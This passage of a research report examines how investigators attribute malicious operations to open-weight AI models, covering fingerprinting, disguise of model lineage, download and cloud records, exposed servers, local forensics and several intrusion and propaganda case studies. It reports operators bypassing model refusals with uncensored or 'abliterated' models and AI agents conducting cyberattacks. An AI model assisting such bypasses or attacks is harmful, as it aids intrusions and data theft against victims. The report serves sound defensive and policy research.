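Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder reports that the accusers' analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

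The accusation had some basis. Yoon and colleagues used the layer-profile method, which did very well in the LeaFBench table. They also showed that a model Alibaba had openly upcycled kept its parent's layer-profile curves.

Zhang and Goldstein point out that LeaFBench does not cover upscaled models, so the high score on it may not apply to a case like Pangu. Yoon and colleagues compared only 12 models in their main analysis, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, though not all of them were parent and child. They also say that the curves partly reflect a model's architecture. Two independent models of similar design might therefore have similar curves, and nobody had measured how often such models reach a correlation of 0.927.

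The accusers' other evidence was weaker. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code contained an Alibaba copyright notice for Qwen. The notice suggests that Huawei reused code, which is common and often permitted, but does not show that it reused weights. Huawei said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

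A test that compares the models unit by unit would be much more persuasive than a correlation between curves. A February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could recompute the accusers' numbers. Both models were public, so the obstacle was the lack of an agreed procedure. In a dispute between governments over a secretly seized model, a neutral party would lack both an agreed procedure and access to the model.

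### Merging, distillation and concealment

Investigators can sometimes recover the recipe of a merged model. Bin Adil and Aamir sample the same positions in the merged model and in each possible parent. Because merging is roughly a weighted average, the samples from the merged model, y, should be the same weighted average of the parents' samples. The parents are usually fine-tuned versions of one base and therefore almost identical, so the method first subtracts the base's samples, x₀:

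$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i (x_i - x_0)$$

This leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made, which differ from parent to parent. The fitted values βᵢ are the parents' shares. The creator of Monarch-7B had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the method recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the tool did not certify the model as a merge, because two of its parents were very similar and the merging technique had added noise.

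The method also depends on testing the right candidate models. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the fit assigned a 44% share to a grandparent. If an operator had merged a private model into the seized one, an investigator could probably still identify the common base model but should not trust the estimated shares.

Distillation is a harder limit because no weights-only test can link a distilled model to the model it imitates if training started from random weights. But much of what developers call distillation starts from an existing model. For example, DeepSeek trained other companies' open-weight models to imitate its own R1. *TokenPrint* ranked the correct base among its top two candidates for all five of these models that it tested. A lineage test on one of them would identify the base but would not show that most of the new behaviour came from DeepSeek.

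An operator could also disguise a model deliberately. Bin Adil and Aamir say that rearranging a model can defeat three of the four kinds of evidence their tool uses, and they cite 2025 research by Nasery and colleagues that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot list every possible disguise, so failing to find a match never proves that two models are unrelated.

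Crude damage is less likely to hide a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the token tables of two models. Both models then scored close to chance on a standard knowledge test, but MDIR's similarity score stayed above 99% of its maximum. Operators who don't expect their server to be seized may also see no reason to disguise the model on it.

### Searching millions of public models

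Computing time is not the main obstacle to sampling every model on Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to sample a typical model, so sampling all of them would take one computer 11 years, or a thousand computers four days.

False matches are a bigger problem. If an investigator compared a seized model with 2.9 million unrelated ones and accepted any p-value of 0.01 or less, about 29,000 would match by chance. To keep the overall risk of a false match at 5%, each comparison would need a p-value below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The shuffling test would need 58 million copies to produce a p-value that low, but the faster version easily does so when models are related.

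Tools without a proven error rate need far more testing before anyone uses them to search all of Hugging Face. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Even if those comparisons were fully independent, the true rate could be as high as 2.8%, which would mean about 80,000 false matches across Hugging Face. An investigator should start with the few dozen major base models and then search only the family that matched.

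### What a court or treaty inspector would need

A court or a treaty inspector would first need to know how often the test is wrong. A mathematical proof supports the p-values of Zhu and colleagues, so a sceptical government can check the proof's assumptions instead of trusting the accuser's examples. But a p-value accounts only for coincidence, and a mislabelled file or a programming error is far more likely than one chance in 10⁴⁷⁵⁰. Once a p-value is small enough to rule out chance, an even smaller one adds nothing to the case.

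The parties should also choose the test in advance, because tests can disagree. SOLAR-10.7B's developer built it from the layers of a smaller model, Mistral 7B. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match between the two models and a difference in their number of layers, while MDIR showed which of Mistral's layers SOLAR contains. If the parties chose after seeing the results, each could pick a test that favored its side.

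The other side also has to be able to repeat the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir publish their code and data, show the scores of unrelated models beside each result, and say only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a given model. These are good rules for any accuser, but repeating the test on a seized model also requires its weights. A government may not want to share them if doing so could reveal how it got them or help others cause harm. It could let a neutral laboratory run the test, or share only a small sample of the weights, but then the other side would have to trust that the sample was genuine.

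The chain of custody, the record of who has held the evidence and when, matters more than the statistics, because anyone can download Llama 3, fine-tune it on propaganda and claim to have found it on a rival's server. The lineage test would correctly link that model to Llama 3 even though the claim about the server was false. Investigators can detect later tampering if, when they seize a model, they compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit the hash with a third party. The hash cannot show where the file came from, so investigators would also want disk records, witnesses and ideally a joint seizure.

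Investigators would also need evidence that the operator used the model in the operation. If the seized model assigns a much higher probability to the operation's published articles than its public base model does, that is a good sign that the operator used it, provided nobody trained it on those articles afterwards.

### What a match proves

If the chain of custody is sound, a match can establish almost beyond doubt which public model an operator started from. It does not show who obtained that model, so an accused government can accept the result and still reply that anyone could have downloaded the model.

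A match is more informative when few people had the parent model. If a seized model descends from one that its developer never released, investigators can ask who had access to the parent or who stole it. If two servers in different countries hold the same private derivative, the two operators probably share a supplier or are the same group. But an operator who downloads a popular model and runs it unchanged has a file identical to everyone else's, so investigators have to look for evidence of the download or of the computer that ran it.

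## Traces left by downloads, rented computing and hosting

An operator who runs a popular model unchanged still has to get the file and find a computer to run it on. Both steps can leave non-output traces, meaning evidence of AI use other than the text or images the model produces. Most of these are ordinary business records that don't mention AI. Records of what the model wrote are usually on the operator's own machine.

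The table follows a deployment from download to seizure of the machine. The periods are typical and vary by company and country.

| Step | What it can leave | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the model | The file's name, the time, a network address and perhaps an account | The repository or mirror site | Until the company deletes its logs |
| Buying processors | An invoice and a delivery address | The seller | Usually years |
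| Renting processors | Customer details, hours of use and the network addresses that managed the machine | The rental company | Usually years for bills, often much less for technical logs |
| Paying | The payer's account, the amount and the date | A bank or card company, or a public ledger for most cryptocurrencies | Usually years, or permanently on a public ledger |
| Sending data over the internet | The size, time and destination of each transfer | The internet provider | Depends on national law |
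| Leaving the model open to the internet | The server's address and a list of its models | Companies that scan the internet | As long as they keep their archives |
| Using the model | Model files, prompts and sometimes answers on the disk | The operator | Until someone deletes them, and sometimes longer |
| Using the model | Prompts and answers in the computer's memory | The operator | Until the program closes or the machine shuts down |

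### Downloads and mirror copies

To send someone a file, a server needs the file's name and the recipient's network address, so Hugging Face can log both, along with the time and, if the user has logged in, the account. Outsiders see only a running total of downloads for each model. In one dataset of models on Hugging Face, the all-time totals range from zero to 2.67 billion.

These totals are a poor guide to how many people have a model. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts, and one person may share a single download with a hundred colleagues. Totals can also be faked. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool that finds personal information in text, reached 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a figure the attackers may have inflated.

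Some developers gate their models. For example, *GGUF metadata array length parser DoS PoC*, a Hugging Face repository containing a harmless test file, requires visitors to log in, accept conditions and agree to share their contact information. Gating gives an investigator an account and an email address as well as a network address, but anyone can open an email account under an invented name.

A gate also covers only the developer's own repository, and many people download models from other repositories. Hugging Face lists one user's compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 and another's "uncensored" derivative of Google's Gemma. In January 2026 the site listed 156,838 models in GGUF, a popular file format for running models at home, uploaded by more than 2,500 accounts, according to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*. An operator who wants a small, uncensored model may never visit the original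 developer's page.

In November 2026, the security research group malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that the total reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November. These public totals do not show who has copies of the models.

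One of the five models also had a copy in Ollama's model library. Anyone who downloaded it there would be missing from Hugging Face's records. If someone hands over a model on a memory stick, no company has a record of the transfer.

Suppose an investigator did obtain a complete download list. Let N be the number of people on it and q the share of them who match some other clue by coincidence, such as having bought a domain name from the same small company as the operation. The expected number of innocent matches is then

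$$N \times q$$

If each of the roughly 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b came from a different person and q is one in 10,000, one month's list would contain about 300 innocent matches. For a derivative with 2,428 downloads, the expected number is about 0.24, so anyone who matched would deserve a close look. Download lists are therefore most useful for obscure models. A suspect who isn't on the list can't be ruled out, because they may have used a mirror.

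The operator's internet provider may also have noticed a large transfer from Hugging Face, but encryption normally hides which file it was. A compressed eight-billion-parameter model is four or five gigabytes, about the size of a film.

### From a home computer to a cluster

The size of a model largely determines whether the operator needs a supplier. Its weights take up roughly

$$\text{memory in bytes} \approx \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

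An eight-billion-parameter model, the size that CopyCop appears to have used, needs about 4 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on an ordinary graphics card. At 50 tokens a second, it could write 1,000 articles of 700 tokens each in about four hours. The retailer would have a record of the card's sale, but the sale would look the same as millions of purchases by people who play video games.

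A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. Few people own a cluster like this, so an operator usually has to buy or rent one from a company that knows its customers.

Even sales of the most powerful chips are hard to track. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* notes that Nvidia may export these chips only to approved companies, but that its B300 processors recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their processor imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could reveal an undeclared cluster, but not what its users do with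 it.

Compression is also making it possible to run larger models at home. LocalAI's *model gallery list* includes a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model, compressed to about 2 bits per weight. It needs about 38 GB of memory, most of which can be ordinary computer memory rather than the graphics card's, and a fast disk for the rest. The setup depends on experimental software, and compressing a model this heavily usually makes it somewhat less capable. But an investigator can't assume that anyone running a model of this size rented a data-centre processor.

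### Identity checks on cloud customers

If a rental company doesn't have a customer's prompts, the value of its evidence depends on how well it knows who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compared the proposal to the "know your customer" checks that other industries already carry out.

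Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) lists the minimum information that companies would collect:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the network addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account

Network addresses might help an investigator most. They are harder to fake than names, and an operator could manage both a rented processor and a fake news site from the same address.

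Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large AI model. Downloading a finished model and using it to write articles involves no training, so it would not have triggered a report. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a March 2025 copy of the text.

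A different US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies in China and certain other countries from renting American chips that they are not allowed to buy. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that it is an interim final rule, so BIS can enforce it while accepting comments until 18 January 2027.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100 or H200 processors. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies to a subsidiary based elsewhere if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the listed countries, which include Russia and Iran.

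Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from these countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre won't provide the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that want American chips therefore have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, and their records could help investigators.

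But the rule will produce little evidence about most covert operations. Even a trillion-parameter model needs only about 2% of the threshold, and a model like CopyCop's needs a single processor. The checks also cover who owns the customer and how much computing power it gets, not what it does with a model.

The rule's legal basis may be open to challenge. BIS previously advised that its export regulations did not cover merely providing computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. BIS now maintains that a rule it issued in 2023 already banned such rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open amusement.

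### Compute providers as a source of visibility

Cloud companies could do more than check identities. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers how to find out where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It suggests that compute providers, which supply the hardware, could restore some of the visibility lost when people run downloaded models themselves.

They argue that a deployment with vast numbers of agents could do unusual harm, and that it uses so much computing power that a provider should notice. Businesses rent computing power by default, and renting may be cheaper than buying hardware, so many large deployments will probably depend on a provider. If the provider can tell that a customer is running agents, it can ask for proof that the customer has taken certain measures, such as keeping logs or giving each agent an identifier.

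Providers have difficulty telling what their customers are running. Unless a provider inspects the data inside the machine, a bank's customer-service chatbot may look much like a model writing propaganda. Chan and colleagues warn that such inspection could reveal sensitive information about users. Because a few companies dominate the market, monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A provider with poor security could also leak the data it collected.

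Chan and colleagues also propose that the services agents need in order to act could require identifiers. A bank, for example, could refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier from a trusted company. This could work even if the model runs on the operator's own hardware, because the agent still has to contact the bank. But the agent might pretend to be a person, possibly with a forged or stolen identity document. Requiring identifiers everywhere could also push people towards approved companies that log far more than they need to. To limit that risk, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers for fewer services, prioritising high-risk ones such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals.

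This approach is promising for biological weapons, where a private conversation with a model may leave no outside evidence. The operator would still need materials or laboratory work, and a supplier that checks its customers would have a record whether or not AI was involved. The approach is less useful against an influence campaign, which needs only websites and social media accounts.

### Surveys of exposed servers

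An operator may reveal a self-hosted model by accident. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Scanning companies can then find the server and query it for a list of its models.

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 10,600 public Ollama servers in September 2025. Of these, 1,500 responded to at least one of two test prompts. More than a quarter were not on Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel through which other computers connect, so scanning only that port would have missed them.

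*Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, reports the much larger count of 175,000 from 293 days of internet scanning. The two figures are compatible because the larger one includes every server that appeared at any time during the project. SentinelLABS saw 36% of these servers only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. An investigator who checks an address a month after an operation may therefore find nothing there.

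The scanning companies' archives could still help an investigator who already knows the address of an operation's server. An old scan might show what was on the server at the time, and the operator cannot delete that record. SentinelLABS, for example, recorded which models the servers offered and, where visible, the standing instructions their owners had given the models. At least 201 servers had standard instructions for removing safeguards. A scan would not prove who was using the model, since strangers often hijack exposed servers.

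Finding a server's owner is harder. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16–19% of the servers, depending on the method, and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. That share is a misleading measure of how many owners an investigator could identify. The company that runs a network may know which customer had an address even if a scanner can't tell what type of network it belongs to. A scanner may also correctly place a server on a home internet connection when nobody outside the provider knows whose home it is.

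An investigator would often need a foreign government's help to find this out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% of the servers were in China and that the United States, Germany, France and Russia also had large numbers.

The model itself will rarely identify an owner. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count SentinelLABS made. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, and 48% of servers had at least one model in the same 4-bit format. Finding a compressed Llama model on a suspect's server would be weak evidence because such models are common.

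### Files and histories on a seized machine

Seizing the computer can give investigators much of what provider logs would have contained. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three popular programs for running models at home, on both Windows and Linux. Murtuza entered ten prompts in each, shut the computers down normally and searched copies of their disks.

| Program | What the main history on the disk contained | What was missing from it |
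|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and the answers, with times, the model's name and settings | Nothing from the test conversations |
| Ollama | All prompts typed into its own command line | The answers, and any prompts sent by other software |
| llama.cpp | The commands that started the program, including any prompt within them | Everything typed during an interactive session |

LM Studio left the most evidence because it is designed for convenience. It saves conversations in readable files so that users can find them later. It also keeps a separate record of requests from other software, which could reveal an automated operation that never used the chat window. If a user gives the model documents to read, LM Studio may keep copies of the text even after the user deletes the originals.

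The model files can show where they came from. LM Studio stores each model in folders named after its Hugging Face publisher and repository, so renaming the file does not hide its source. If the repository is obscure, its download list may be worth requesting. Ollama lists each model's components with their cryptographic hashes, which an investigator can compare with those of the public version. GGUF files also describe the model's design, size and compression.

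A chat log that contains the exact text of a published propaganda article, dated shortly before publication, would be about as informative as a match in a provider's logs. It would also tie the text to a particular computer, but investigators would still need to show who was using it. Whoever has the computer can also edit the files or change its clock, so a government that seized it could be accused of doing so. Murtuza recommends that developers offer logs in which each entry includes a hash linked to the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. The feature would be optional, and covert operators are unlikely to turn it on.

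These recovery rates come from clean test machines and ten harmless prompts. Investigators may do worse with a computer used for months, because new files overwrite old ones. Murtuza also assumes that the suspect is not a highly capable state actor and does not use advanced methods to hide evidence, such as full-disk encryption. That assumption suits many criminal cases but excludes some of the operators who would matter most under an international agreement.

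The prompts from an interactive llama.cpp session may exist only in the computer's memory, so investigators have to copy the memory before the program closes. If they are too late, Windows may still have a record that a program such as Ollama or LM Studio ran, but that record does not show what the user asked it.

Murtuza suggests that the choice of program is a clue, since a sophisticated operator would probably prefer llama.cpp, which leaves fewer traces. But the choice is weak evidence, because many ordinary programmers use llama.cpp and both of the other programs rely on it.

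The study did not cover cloud servers, whose disks belong to the rental company. The company may erase a disk and give the space to another customer as soon as the operator stops paying. An investigator who traces an operation to a rented server has to ask the company to preserve the disk before that happens.

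## How investigators identified operations that ran on open-weight models

In most published cases, investigators identified the model an operation used by examining files on the operator's server, the operator's public remarks or the malware's code. Some operations reached open-weight models through a company's service, so provider logs should exist.

### CopyCop

Recorded Future identified CopyCop's model by narrowing down the possibilities in five steps:

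1. The network used a language model. Its websites published text that the model had addressed to its operators. An article from February 2025 included the model's remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023, and another ended with a note on what "this rewrite" aimed to do.
2. The operators ran the model themselves. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the websites, claimed as much to French media in June 2025. Footage of an interview shows a script that uses Ollama. In March 2025 a web address tied to him also had a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with self-hosted models.
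3. The model belonged to the Llama family. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. He also admitted asking TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles with which to fine-tune Western models.
4. It was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, because the date on which that model's training data ends is close to the one in the article.
5. It was one of two particular derivatives, because these were the most popular uncensored versions on Hugging Face and in Ollama's library.

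The last two steps are weak. Models often misstate when their training data ends, as Recorded Future acknowledges. Recorded Future also writes "Llama 3" in some places and "Llama 3.1" in others. Meta's documentation gives March 2023 as the end date for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and December 2023 for Llama 3.1, so the article fits Llama 3 better. Popularity is a sensible basis for a guess but is not evidence about this particular operator. If Dougan did fine-tune a model on TASS articles, he was using a private derivative rather than either of the two public ones.

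The second and third steps rely heavily on Dougan's own statements. He may want to appear independent of Western companies, and his network has set up websites to mock the people who investigate it. But the Washington Post and the US Treasury had already linked him to self-hosted servers that the GRU helped pay for.

The evidence about who ran CopyCop doesn't depend on which AI model the network used. Someone registered 35 US-themed websites on a single day in January 2025. The sites used Cloudflare, a service that hides a website's real server, but Recorded Future traced them to one server address. That address also hosted the website of a fake fact-checking organisation, whose German page was on a Russian server that almost certainly hosts Dougan's personal projects. Recorded Future also found at least 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators had used to register the French websites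 in groups. Researchers at Microsoft, Clemson University and the French government agency VIGINUM broadly agreed with Recorded Future's earlier account of the network.

Recorded Future also found that pro-Russian influencers repeatedly promoted the stories. Two of them posted identical text within 20 minutes of each other when sharing articles from a related Russian organisation. This suggests coordination, but it is weaker evidence of a common operator than shared servers, because influencers may promote a story for money or out of conviction without knowing who wrote it.

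Recorded Future uses the US intelligence agencies' probability scale, on which "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certainly" 95–99%. It was therefore more confident about the operator ("very likely") than about the choice of Llama 3 ("likely"). It rated self-hosting "very likely" in one passage and "likely" in another.

Using an uncensored model may also have made CopyCop easier to catch. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's operators seem to have struggled to get articles in the format they wanted. Some of the model's messages about unclear instructions ended up on the websites.

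### A DeepSeek operation that used DeepSeek's own service

In July 2026 Unit 42 published a case that is easy to mistake for self-hosting. A Chinese-speaking hacker, known as knaithe or KnYuan, had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. The hacker sent the agent instructions through Telegram. While following one, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's entire workspace to the internet.

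Unit 42 identified the models the hacker used from session logs and configuration files in the workspace. Andy Piazza, a director of threat research at Unit 42, told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the hacker was giving the models.

The configuration files also listed the address each tool sent its requests to. None of the listed models was self-hosted. Requests to DeepSeek went directly to DeepSeek's service. The hacker had set up the Chinese models Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax through Alibaba's cloud service, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through an intermediary.

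DeepSeek may therefore have a record of the whole operation. The exposed folder included API keys, the codes that link requests to a customer's account, so DeepSeek could probably identify the customer. A foreign investigator would need cooperation from DeepSeek or the Chinese authorities.

OpenAI's part in the case shows how useful a provider can be. The hacker had set Codex not to save its answers. Unit 42 found no Codex conversations on the server and could not confirm that the hacker had used Codex in the attacks. But the setting did not affect OpenAI's own safety records. OpenAI's systems had flagged and disabled an account that the company believes belonged to the same campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings.

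The victims could hardly have worked out that DeepSeek was involved. All the break-ins that Unit 42 confirmed came from the hacker's manual work, and the attacks that DeepSeek ran by itself failed. Most of DeepSeek's targets would have seen no more than a few probes of the kind that any server on the internet often receives.

Unit 42 identified the hacker through activity on GitHub, where knaithe maintained a tool that collects news about software vulnerabilities. Unit 42 places the hacker in Zhuhai, China, a judgement that Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes as moderate-confidence. Unit 42 considers the hacker an opportunist and does not claim that a government was involved.

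### BOSSAI

*BOSSAI*, which the security company Acronis published on 4 November 2026, describes a partly self-hosted operation. A lone operator in Taiwan directed 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries and stole medical and personal data from universities and emergency services.

The operator used commercial models to build the system, but these models repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, as did the Chinese open-weight models the operator tried. The operator then locally ran "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals, but these were less effective and made many mistakes.

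Acronis found all this in much the same way as Unit 42. According to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, the company came across a misconfigured development server with more than 90,000 files, including chat histories and about nine gigabytes of logs. The article also mentions rented processors. If the abliterated models ran on those, a rental company should have the operator's payment records.

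An investigator could also use the refusals, because an operator who self-hosts only after a hosted model refuses may leave logs of the attack's early stages with the provider. The messaging accounts are another lead. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the operator gave the agents their tasks through WeChat and LINE.

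Acronis does not know whether the operator works for anyone, though it presumes the motive was money. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) connects BOSSAI to a Taiwanese investigation into the sale of ambulance data to funeral homes. The investigation has identified three suspects and led to two detentions. Its link to BOSSAI is unconfirmed, but if it is correct, either more than one person ran the operation or some of the suspects only bought or sold the data.

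### Malware that calls an open-weight model

Some malware sends requests to a language model while running on a victim's computer. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported an early example called LameHug in July 2025. Attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian officials. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service.

Investigators could easily identify the model because LameHug's code had to name it in order to request it. The code also contained Hugging Face access keys, which investigators could use to trace the accounts behind the requests. CERT-UA attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to the GRU. The model was Chinese and freely available, so its use would not have pointed to Russia.

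In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it described as the first known ransomware powered by AI. The program was designed to use a self-hosted model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, through Ollama, and ESET found the model's name in the code. ESET noted that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept and that nobody had seen it in a real attack.

Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, during testing. ESET had correctly identified the model and how it ran, but nothing in the program showed that academics had written it. If someone had planted the same file on a government's network, that government could easily have mistaken a university experiment for a hostile act.

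### Cases in which the model or the hosting is unknown

Investigators cannot always identify the model from recovered files. In July 2026 hackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security company Dream later found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers identified two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, from the files but could not determine which model the agents used.

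TechRadar nevertheless reported that the attack used "eight open-source AI models". Tom's Hardware reported that at most eight agents ran at the same time. The programs that directed the agents were open source, but such programs can also work with closed models. The headline is therefore not enough evidence to count this as a case of open-weight misuse.

Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group or country, but it saw a high probability of a link to China because the operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese. Tenable thought the most likely explanation was a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, with direct state sponsorship a close second. It also considered a false flag, in which someone else tried to make China look responsible.

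Operation Snowball targeted a European telecoms company and 13 affiliated firms. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that the founder of Malbear Labs, a non-profit that studies malware, found the operation's server during a routine check in November 2026. Transcripts of more than 70 sessions showed that the model was DeepSeek Flash. Știrile ProTV does not specify whether the model ran on that server or the server sent requests to a hosting company. The operator wrote in Chinese and is otherwise unknown.

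The table sets out the answers for all seven cases.

| Case | Model | How it ran | What identified the model | What identified the operator | Confidence about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Probably an uncensored Llama 3 derivative | Probably self-hosted | Dougan's remarks, a script on television and text left in articles | Shared servers, website registrations and government findings | "Very likely" |
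| knaithe | Mainly DeepSeek | Through DeepSeek's service | Logs and settings on an exposed server | Aliases and GitHub activity | Moderate |
| BOSSAI | Commercial and abliterated models | Partly self-hosted | Files on an exposed server | Material on the same server | Located in Taiwan; affiliation unknown |
| Taiwanese government | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing | Language | High probability of a link to China, but no group named |
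| Operation Snowball | DeepSeek Flash | Unclear | Transcripts on an exposed server | Language only | Operator unknown |
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Through Hugging Face's service | The malware's code | CERT-UA's link to a known group | Moderate |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b | Designed for self-hosting | The malware's code | Its authors came forward | Confirmed |

### Mistakes, infrastructure and style

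None of the investigators reported identifying a model from its writing style, a watermark or a lineage test. CopyCop is the closest to an exception, because text in the published articles helped narrow down the model. But that text helped because it stated the model's knowledge cutoff date, and a careful editor would have deleted it. After such an edit, investigators could still have run a style classifier on the rest of each article.

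Investigators learned much of what they know from operators' mistakes. Knaithe, BOSSAI and Operation Snowball all came to light because of an accessible server. Similar mistakes helped investigators study other AI-assisted intrusions. In a case of stolen cryptocurrency credentials, CloudSEK's primary source for all its evidence was an operator's exposed home directory. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes how the security company Hunt.io followed an attack on the ministry through an open folder on a staging server.

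AI agents may make such mistakes more common. In knaithe's case the agent itself exposed the files, and Unit 42 points out that an operator working by hand would not have created many of the records. But agents will probably improve, and an operator can correct this error by changing how the agent shares files.

Malware is different because its code has to specify a model, or at least a server that provides one. But if the malware contacts the operator's own server, the model name in the code may be a label the operator chose, and investigators would need access to the server to check it.

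An exposed server usually reveals more about the model than about the person using it, so investigators in several of these cases relied on the operator's language. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, found a cryptocurrency-mining operator who wrote almost entirely in colloquial Turkish. Talos was confident that the operator spoke Turkish but less confident that the operator was in Turkey, and it cautions that language alone cannot establish nationality or location. In a treaty dispute, evidence that an operator speaks Chinese would fall far short of showing that the Chinese government was responsible.

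Investigators also link attacks to known groups by their habits, such as reusing the same malware. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects this to become much harder. He discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware collection to seven families of remote-access tools. If a group can easily write new tools for each attack, investigators are less able to recognise it by its old ones. They would then rely even more on evidence from servers, payments and registrations.

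### Selection bias

These cases cannot show how often investigators catch operators who self-host, because an operation that nobody notices never appears in a report. They also exaggerate how careless operators are. Suppose that 5% of operators leave a server exposed and researchers publish half of those cases, but only 1% of the rest. The share of published cases that involve an exposed server is then

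$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 72\%$$

In this invented example, a reader of the published cases would conclude that most operators make the mistake, although only 5% do. The overall detection rate would be about 3.5%, but nobody could calculate it from the published cases alone.

The people who get caught may also differ from those who matter most to an agreement between states. Knaithe and the BOSSAI operator seem to have worked alone, and Dougan discussed his methods on camera. A disciplined intelligence agency that ran a model on its own hardware would be much less likely to appear in the table, so the absence of such agencies is not evidence that they don't self-host.

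Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Cisco Talos studied how criminals use AI by gathering prompt logs and other files the criminals had left behind. Many of these logs come from programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which normally use hosted models, so the collection probably underrepresents people who self-host. One operator in the collection switched to an uncensored model after the original refused to look for vulnerabilities in an app, and then had considerable success. Talos does not say how many others did the same.

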